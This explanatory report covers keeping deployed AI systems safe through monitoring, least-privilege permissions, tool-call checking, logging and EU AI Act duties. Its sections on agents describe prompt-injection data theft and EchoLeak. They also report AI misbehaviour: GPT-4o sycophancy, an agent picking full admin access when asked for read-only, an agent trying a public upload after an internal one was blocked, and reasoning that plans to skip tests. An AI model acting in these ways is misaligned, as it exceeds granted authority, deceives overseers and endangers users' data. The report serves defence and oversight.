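# Keeping AI systems safe after release: monitoring and maintenance in homes, workplaces and courts

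## Why a tested AI system can become unsafe after release

Before releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) system, organisations set it tasks, score its answers and look for dangerous behaviour. They use the results to decide whether it is fit for use. Those results describe one version, under the conditions of the test, at one time. After release, developers update the software, people use it in ways nobody anticipated, and the world around it changes. An employer or a hospital may therefore learn little from a March test result about how the same product behaves in September.

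A model is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set its internal numbers, called weights, by training it on data. Most people use a model as part of an AI system, which also includes instructions, tools, data sources, filters and an interface. For example, the chat service ChatGPT is a system that the company OpenAI built around the model GPT-4o. Some systems, called agents, produce text and also take actions through tools, such as sending a message or changing a file.

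The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and offers it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as an employer that sorts job applications with it. One organisation can be both.

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or surroundings that makes earlier test results a poorer guide. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, for a shift in the incoming data alone. The usual response to drift is post-deployment monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not. It defines post-deployment as the whole period after a system enters at least partial working use, such as a trial in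 two branch offices.

### Four sources of change

The most obvious source of change is a new version of the model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes to training that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the signal that had held flattery in check. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the version in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The problem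 was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI began a rollback to the earlier version on Monday 28 April.

A provider can also change how a system behaves without changing the model, by altering the software and instructions around it. In March and April 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, had become worse. The model's weights had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning and introduced a bug that made the system discard its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. It had also added a line to the standing instructions that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most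 final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from that line, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop. Worse code is mostly an inconvenience, but a line that accidentally weakened a safety instruction would have reached users in the same way.

A system can do worse after release even if nobody changes it, because different people give it different inputs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had doctors write ten medical scenarios and asked 1,298 adults in the UK to name the likely conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. When given the full text of a scenario, three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than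 34.5% of cases. A control group, most of whom searched the internet or relied on what they knew, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one as the people who used the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In the worst case, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

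The percentages may not apply to current systems, because these models are old by the standards of 2026 and the participants were imagining an illness rather than suffering one. The mechanism is harder to dismiss, because patients mention only what seems worth mentioning and so may leave out details that a tester would include.

A system's surroundings can change within an hour. One Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a confirmation check before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, causing delays that added to the congestion. Waymo had set up the confirmation rule during its early deployment,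 and it had worked in smaller outages. A commentary from Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is difficult to resolve for an operator that treats each vehicle as independent. A test of a single car would not have reproduced the problem, because it came from the number of cars requesting checks at once.

### Why passing the tests does not settle the matter

These companies' problems were partly due to too little testing. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and after the rollback it committed to adding one. But more testing of the same kind has limits that extra effort only partly removes.

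The same AI system can give different results on the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two collections of tasks, one of general errands involving web browsing and files and the other of simulated airline customer service. They ran every task five times and switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the settings allowed. For each task they used the share of successful runs, *p*, to calculate a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)², and they averaged these scores over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, since both are predictable. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

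Consistency on this measure was low for every model, so one pass on a task is weak evidence about the next attempt. Overall reliability, which also includes tolerance of disturbances and the quality of an agent's confidence estimates, had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose a good deal. The newest models did break fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, and their stated confidence matched their results more closely. The study covers just two collections of tasks, with a single software set-up for each. How much the inconsistency matters depends on who checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, and still be unacceptable when it works unattended.

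Test conditions are also narrow. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, usually keeps the wording, tools and databases the same, but in real use databases migrate and suppliers change their formats. Many of the models in the reliability study did worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction. Bean and colleagues found that models' scores on examination questions about a set of medical conditions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models for the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% but people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Simulated patients were not a much better guide, because they did better than the real participants and varied less. Rao and colleagues also cite findings that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

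A system can also become unsafe when people start using it differently. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI acknowledged that users had come to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT, which was much less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus for the company. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly users at 500 million. A trial with a small number of them, judged by whether they liked the answers, was poorly suited to finding out how flattery affects someone in distress.

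### What practitioners can and cannot yet monitor

Somebody therefore has to measure systems in use, and the NIST publication AI 800-4 (March 2026) surveys how much is known about doing so. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and a larger one with 157 attendees. Rao and colleagues count about 200 outside experts, alongside staff from more than ten agencies. (An appendix gives a total of over 250 participants, but the three attendance figures add up to 216.) They also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and following citations to find the rest. To arrive at six monitoring categories, staff drafted a set, partly with suggestions from three language models, and revised it after workshop participants criticised it.

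| Category | Question | An example of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | A coding agent writes worse code after a change of instructions |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Requests for confirmation pile up during a power cut |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? | A chatbot flatters its users |
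| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | An outsider tricks an agent into disclosing files |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to the relevant laws and rules? | Users breach the terms of service and nobody notices |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | A harm spreads thinly over thousands of people |

The general finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. Participants had no agreed standard for what to measure, and asked how far a system's behaviour should deviate before someone steps in. They often had no correct answers to check live outputs against, because such answers come late, cost too much or never come. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, so researchers may have neglected them, and the medical study suggests that this neglect would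 be harmful.

The workshop hosts worked from notes and chat logs, and two of the workshops were by invitation. The organisers asked people what they found difficult, but nobody measured how often monitoring fails. The literature review stopped at June 2025, so it leaves out later methods.

### Who can see what

The problem is difficult partly because no single party has all the facts. The provider has the closest view of the model, including which version is running, what changed in the last update, and how it scored. The deployer sees which staff consult the system, on which cases, and whether they follow its output. The affected person sees the harm, but may be a job applicant or a patient who has never used the system and doesn't know which version produced the result.

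Developers, deployers and affected people each see only part of what happens after release. A developer whose model runs inside other firms' products learns how people use it only if those firms monitor use and share what they find. A deployer cannot see the work questions its staff put to a chatbot through private accounts. Affected people may not know that they can report a problem, or may find reporting too much trouble. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, there may be no central party that sees how the model is used and no way to recall it. Information is less divided for a consumer chat service, because the provider runs the system and can see both the model and the conversations.

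The Claude Code episode is a small example of a company and its users combining what they knew. At first Anthropic could not tell the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and its internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the faults. It credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the repair possible. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position*, want governments to do something similar on a larger scale by combining information about how firms integrate models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and impacts follow. Besides the technical obstacles, activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and companies have reasons to withhold unflattering facts.

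### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes some of this work a legal duty. The Act sorts AI into four classes of risk, according to a guide in the National Law Review. It prohibits some practices, such as social scoring. It sets the heaviest duties for high-risk systems, which are either used in listed sensitive areas, including employment and the administration of justice, or act as safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Limited-risk systems are subject to disclosure rules, so that a chatbot's users know they are dealing with AI. All other systems, such as spam filters, are minimal-risk and face almost no obligations.

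The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties, including managing risk throughout the system's life, monitoring it after sale and reporting incidents. The deployer must arrange human oversight, monitor the system in operation, keep its logs and inform workers. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a system, substantially modifies it or starts using it for a high-risk purpose. The Act counts only professional users as deployers, so a private person using a system at home is not one.

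The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Systems already on the market before those dates come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore use a hiring system bought in mid-2027 for years without these duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. Tying the duties to design changes is awkward because a change in users or surroundings can make a system less safe even when its design stays the same.

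### The order of the work

Whoever is responsible for maintenance, the tasks depend on one another and so follow a rough order. Limiting the system's access comes first because it caps the damage from failures that nobody foresaw. The next task is to log what the system does, which provides a baseline, a measured record of its behaviour for later comparison. Without one, a decline remains an impression that some users have and others do not. With one, the operator can look for drift, using statistical tests among other methods, and can check each update before and during release. If a failure still gets through, the operator has to contain it and then repair the system or return it to an earlier version. The failure is then reported to the authorities and the public so that others running the same system can act. Counting incidents comes last because nobody can judge whether they are becoming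 more common until many organisations have reported them in comparable terms.

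## Giving the system only the access it needs

Software engineers limit a program's access by following the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A privilege is a permission, such as reading a file or sending a payment. The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. The principle is one of eight for keeping stored information safe in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

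Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a program has no access until someone grants it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in. The principle makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission that a program needs, the program stops and someone complains. If the administrator instead works from a list of forbidden actions and leaves one off, everything runs normally and the gap may go unnoticed. Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Under this principle, designers should also distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Four decades later, Levchenko (2017) still taught the list to computer security students in *Principles*.

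### When the program chooses its own actions

A conventional program follows steps a programmer wrote in advance, so an administrator can read the code to work out what access it needs. An agent asked to "sort out my travel for Thursday" chooses the steps itself, and may choose different ones next week. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege is both more important and harder to achieve for agents. People value agents for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them a wide range of tools and passwords at the start.

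Even for a known task, there may be no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for programs that connect to their services. For 29.8–33.3% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google ones, several minimal sets were sufficient, and each authorised different operations. Someone has to choose between them, and the available rankings help little. Microsoft's scale puts a permission that reaches 355 of its service's functions on the same level as one that reaches 11.

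Letting agents choose how much access to use works badly. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), which covered 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in more than 30% of cases, according to a summary in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). Remedies under study include telling the agent to prefer the weakest tool and training it to retry before using a stronger one. Both leave the decision to the model, whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four widely used models with real tools and permissions. On average, attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases against agents that decided step by step and in 79.05% against agents that planned first.

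### Prompt injection

Many attacks on agents rely on prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text in a document, message or web page as an instruction. This can happen because the user's request, the provider's standing instructions and the contents of an email all reach the model as one sequence of text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish between these sources. If a stranger's email demands a payment, the model may start making it, even though a clerk reading the same email would know that the stranger is not the boss.

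In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", identified three features that together let an attacker steal data from a system: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. The attacker plants an instruction in the untrusted text that tells the system to send out the private data. The theft fails if any one of the three features is missing. An assistant that reads and sends email has all three, because anyone can write to it. Removing the system's ability to send information out does not prevent other damage, since an agent that follows a planted instruction can still delete files if it has permission to do so.

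Restricting access still matters, even though models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. Without additional safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, and 19.03% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On those figures, a firm that switched models could raise its exposure about two hundredfold without changing any permissions. Willison would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He also argues that stopping 99% of attacks isn't good enough in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

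### Setting the permissions

A small firm might use an AI agent as an office assistant to handle its email, calendar, files and invoices. The firm first lists every tool and data store the agent can reach, including those bundled with the product, and asks what the task requires from each. Simply allowing or blocking a whole tool is too coarse. *Authorization Architectures* sets limits at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which recipient or amount the agent may use, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent may pass on to another agent.

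The next step is to separate read access from write access. An assistant that summarises invoices needs to read the accounts but not change them. Software often bundles the two permissions, and agents do not always pick the narrower option. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and an automatic check caught it choosing a role with full administrative control.

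A program proves its authority with a credential, such as a password or a digital token. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) draws on the older security principle that authority should be minimal, explicit and granted only when needed. For the office assistant, this means a separate credential for each task that expires when the task ends, so that anyone who steals it later cannot use it. For coding agents, Willison recommends credentials that have strict spending limits and reach only non-production accounts, which are separate from the live business.

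Restricting outgoing connections removes the attacker's way of collecting data. Willison considers these connections the easiest of the three features to remove, because the system stays useful without them. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. The model can still read planted instructions, which can distort its answers. OpenAI's security chief recommends the mode for people at elevated risk and acknowledges that users lose some functionality.

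The remaining question is which actions need a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The system first applies the rules that forbid an action, then those that allow one, and sends everything else to a person. The office assistant's rules might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Rule |
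|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar or the shared inbox | It changes nothing | Allow |
| Draft a reply or label a message | Yes | Allow |
| Move an internal meeting | Yes | Allow |
| Send a message outside the firm | No | Ask |
| Pay an invoice | Rarely | Ask |
| Open personnel files or change its own permissions | Often not | Forbid |

Suppose that the assistant takes 200 actions a day and that 5% of them are irreversible. If a member of staff approves only those, the assistant makes 10 requests a day instead of 200. At half a minute each, approvals take 5 minutes a day rather than 100. The other 190 actions go ahead without review, so the firm depends on having sorted them correctly. If the rules misclassify one irreversible action in ten as reversible, one such action goes ahead without approval every day. Writing the rules therefore deserves more care than any single approval. The same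 sorting applies to actions on a door lock in a home or a live company database.

### Checking every tool call

A list of permissions has no effect until something enforces it. Asking the model to follow the list is weak protection, because an attacker can plant an instruction to ignore it. A stronger method is to put a separate program between the agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built such a program, which inspects tool calls, the structured requests through which an agent acts. Each call contains a tool's name and its arguments, such as the recipient and text of a message, so ordinary code can check it without interpreting the model's reasoning.

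A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions, for example "allow chat messages if the recipient is Alice". For every call, the checker takes the following steps:

1. It picks out the rules that concern the tool in question.
2. It tries the forbidding rules first, and blocks the call if one matches.
3. It then tries the allowing rules, and lets the call through if one matches.
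4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

Step 4 applies the principle of fail-safe defaults, which dates from 1975. After an action is blocked, the agent normally receives an error message explaining why and can try to finish the task another way.

One fixed policy would be too loose for some tasks and too tight for others, so Progent has a language model write a policy for each task from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. This creates a new weakness, because the model that proposes the changes reads the same untrusted text as the agent. Shi and colleagues address this by using a solver, a program that settles logical questions by fixed procedures, to compare the old and new policies. If the new policy allows no tool call that the old one did not, Progent applies it automatically. Any other change needs approval. An attacker who fools the language model therefore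 cannot widen the agent's access unless the approver agrees.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's workplace chat, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to chat. The approver accepts this expansion. When the agent learns the user's chat name, the policy automatically narrows to allow posting only to that recipient. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the checker blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

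Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks. GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the policies. The researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, and with other models they completed at most marginally fewer. A cruder defence that removed whole tools before the task began reduced task success more and stopped fewer attacks, because it did not check the arguments in tool calls. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

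Progent's developers ran these tests themselves, on benchmarks rather than in a working office. The large drop is also partly due to GPT-4o, an old model that was easy to fool. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the guarantee depends on complete and correct rules, which people find hard to write. Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person would have told them apart.

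### Approving by habit

Progent and the office assistant both rely on a person to judge the difficult cases. A person who gets too many requests tends to stop paying attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the requests are probably for safe commands.

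An experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 is more informative. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing such requests with an automatic check. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been more careless than people at work. These limitations are less likely to explain the fall in refusals over a session, although testers who clicked through quickly may also have been the ones who reached 50 requests.

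In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to the trouble in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files.

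The person who supervises the office assistant would pass the fiftieth request a quarter of the way through the day if there were 200 requests a day, but would not reach it if there were only 10. Even at the early-session rate of 17%, though, a reviewer would catch only about one dangerous request in six. Cutting the number of requests helps, but approval remains a weak last defence and cannot make up for permissions that were too broad.

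Better approval requests may help people catch unsafe actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each request describe the action plainly, show whether it can be undone, and include an option to modify it. If nobody answers, the agent should wait. People could also approve a whole plan instead of individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, though they may be rejecting plans because they are unhelpful rather than unsafe. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and flagging low-quality approvals.

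Some providers reduce the agent's requests for permission by confining it to a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps its actions from affecting anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. The sandbox protects users only if it is configured correctly, and it must be reconfigured for each new capability.

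Anthropic's auto mode instead has a second model judge each tool call. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its performance did not decline over a session. Willison points out that the other 11% would still have gone through. Unlike Progent's rules, a model's judgement gives no guarantee, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Users may also not know which check applies. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the Claude chatbot, under a setting called "Needs approval", sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user.

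### Reviewing permissions on a schedule

People who tire of permission requests often grant standing permissions, which accumulate. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow practically anything, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Each rule reuses an earlier approval, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. The user approved the rule for one task, but it still applies after the task, the model and the files have changed.

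At a scheduled review, a reviewer withdraws any of these permissions that no current task needs. For the office assistant, the reviewer would check who granted each permission and why, and when the agent last used it, which the activity log should show. A review is also sensible whenever the firm adds a tool or changes the assistant's work. Lists of trusted addresses need reviewing too. In September 2025, Willison relayed a report that Salesforce's list for its agent product still included a web domain whose registration had lapsed. Security researchers registered the domain and showed that customer data could leak to it. Salesforce then corrected the list.

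Many products make access reviews difficult. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, mostly research proposals, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, they found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. Reopening an old session restored the permission. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date, but a buyer can check for the same problem before adopting a system.

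Reviewing agents one at a time can also miss permissions that are dangerous in combination, a problem that *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) addresses. One agent may be allowed to read personnel files and another to send mail outside the firm. Each permission looks reasonable alone, but if the two agents exchange messages, together they have the private data and the outside channel that Willison warns about.

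### What narrow permissions leave open

Permissions can only be as precise as the description of the task. "Deal with my inbox" might mean sorting messages or answering them, so a policy written from that request is based on a guess. If the policy is too narrow, the agent keeps asking for more access and the reviewer tires, while a policy that is too broad gives the agent authority the user never meant to grant.

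An agent can also do harm with tools it is supposed to have. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot prevent such cases. Their example is a seller who tricks a shopping agent into favouring one of several valid products, even though every tool call is legitimate. Progent also does not stop false or manipulative text in an answer. Harm can occur without an attacker too. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying inside their permitted workspace.

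Blocking one action may also lead an agent to try a riskier one, because agents look for alternatives when a request fails. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it. A firm that had restricted only the internal drive would have made the public upload more likely. Nobody can list every alternative in advance, so the operator also needs a record of what the agent tried to do.

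## Logging what the system did

A log is a record of events, written automatically while a system runs. After a failure, investigators use it to work out what the system received, what it did, and what it had permission to do at the time. Because an agent may take different steps when someone reruns a task, the log may be the only evidence of what happened.

The linked record of every step in one task is a trace. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and deployers by default keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as filters and the code that connects the model to its tools. For an agent like the small firm's office assistant, whose permissions and approvals also matter, a trace needs the following fields:

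- the time, with identifiers for the task, the user and the component that acted
- the versions of the model and its standing instructions, and settings such as the amount of randomness
- the input, meaning the user's request and anything the surrounding software added to it
- the material the system retrieved, such as emails and web pages, as the model received it
- the output, including any written reasoning
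- each tool call with its arguments, and the result or error that came back
- the permissions in force
- each human approval, refusal or override, with the text that the person saw

Organisations can easily forget to log the version of the instructions a system was given. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, attributed this to a change in the standing instructions. A log of only the model's version would have missed that change. Organisations can also easily lose the material a system retrieved if they log only the web address, because somebody may later edit the page.

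### A trace of one failed task

In this invented example, an employee asks the office assistant to arrange a meeting between a manager named Ortiz and the firm's outside auditors. The assistant picks 14:00 on Thursday, when Ortiz is already seeing a client.

| Line | Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Task starts | Task 5512, user 17, model version 3.2, instructions version 41 |
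| 2 | 09:14:02 | Permissions | Read calendars: allow. Send outside the firm: ask |
| 3 | 09:14:02 | Request | Find an hour on Thursday afternoon for Ortiz and the auditors, and invite them |
| 4 | 09:14:05 | Tool call | Read Ortiz's calendar, Thursday 12:00–18:00 |
| 5 | 09:14:35 | Tool result | No entries; status: timed out after 30 seconds |
| 6 | 09:14:38 | Reasoning | Ortiz is free all afternoon, so propose 14:00 |
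| 7 | 09:14:40 | Approval request | Send the auditors an invitation for Thursday at 14:00 |
| 8 | 09:15:21 | Approval | User 17 approves |
| 9 | 09:15:22 | Tool call and result | Send invitation; delivered |

Line 5 shows the cause. The calendar service did not respond in time, the connecting software passed on an empty list, and the model treated the list as an empty calendar. If the log had recorded the list but not the status, an investigator could not have ruled out that the calendar really was empty at 09:14 and someone added the client meeting later. Line 7 shows that the approval request did not mention the timeout, so telling staff to read requests more carefully would not prevent the same error.

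The trace doesn't show whether the model received the status or only the list. If it received the status, it missed a warning; otherwise, the connecting software didn't pass the warning on. Separate logs of what each component received and sent would show which happened, which is why Ezell and colleagues want them.

### What information each type of cause requires

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. One incident can have causes of all three types, and each type requires different evidence.

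| Type of cause | Examples | Information that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors: how developers trained and built the system | Misleading standing instructions; a filter that misses an attack | Standing instructions, logs from the software around the model, documentation, records of changes |
| Contextual factors: the task and the surroundings | A vague request; an unavailable tool; a planted instruction | The user's request, outside material, and each tool's version, state and errors |
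| Cognitive errors: what the agent got wrong in doing the task | Overlooking a warning; misreading a request; choosing a bad plan | Written reasoning, responses and actions |

Logs of the system's written reasoning, responses and actions, along with basic data such as timestamps, help with all three types. To rerun the task, an investigator also needs access to the system and a record of its exact version and settings. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators secure access to the model's internal workings, perhaps on the developer's premises.

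Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean a visible flaw in what an agent does, without assuming that agents think as people do. An agent's written reasoning can help locate such a flaw. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. But the reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, and penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. Line 6 of the invented trace is therefore weaker evidence than line 5, which came from the calendar tool.

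Public information often lacks the detail needed for this kind of analysis. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without any action by the user. Researchers reported the weakness and Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices leave out the details that would explain why Copilot complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out which happened and whether the fix was adequate, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, any written reasoning, and the record of changes to Copilot's defences.

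Ezell and colleagues derived their framework from accident investigation in other industries and applied it to EchoLeak using only public facts. They have not shown that investigators with full logs would agree on the causes. Their list of fields to log is still a sensible minimum, because nobody can recover an unlogged field after the event.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, though in much less detail. The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties but did not change their substance. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the main provisions are as follows:

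- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that providers and deployers need for monitoring.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
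- Article 26 places the same retention duty on deployers for the logs under their control.

Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. An authority that makes a reasoned request can obtain logs that the provider controls.

Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, is the only use for which Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies what logs must contain. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For a hiring system, the Act does not expressly require a record of which version of its instructions the system used or what text a reviewer saw.

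Six months may also be too short. A job applicant who suspects discrimination may take longer to gather evidence, and by then the employer may have deleted the log. That deletion would be lawful unless a court found that the system's purpose called for keeping the log longer. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator could still get a full description of the system after the log of what it did is gone.

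### The state of technical standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have drafted a general standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), lists a voting period from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is developing a second standard, prEN 18229-1, that builds on the first to connect its technical content to Article 12. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

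CEN opened the European draft to comments on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027. That would leave providers about six months before the duties for hiring systems and other listed uses begin in December 2027. To speed up their AI standards, CEN and CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the comment stage goes well (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They would then deal with the comments in the next version, so a standard could take effect with faults reviewers had already pointed out.

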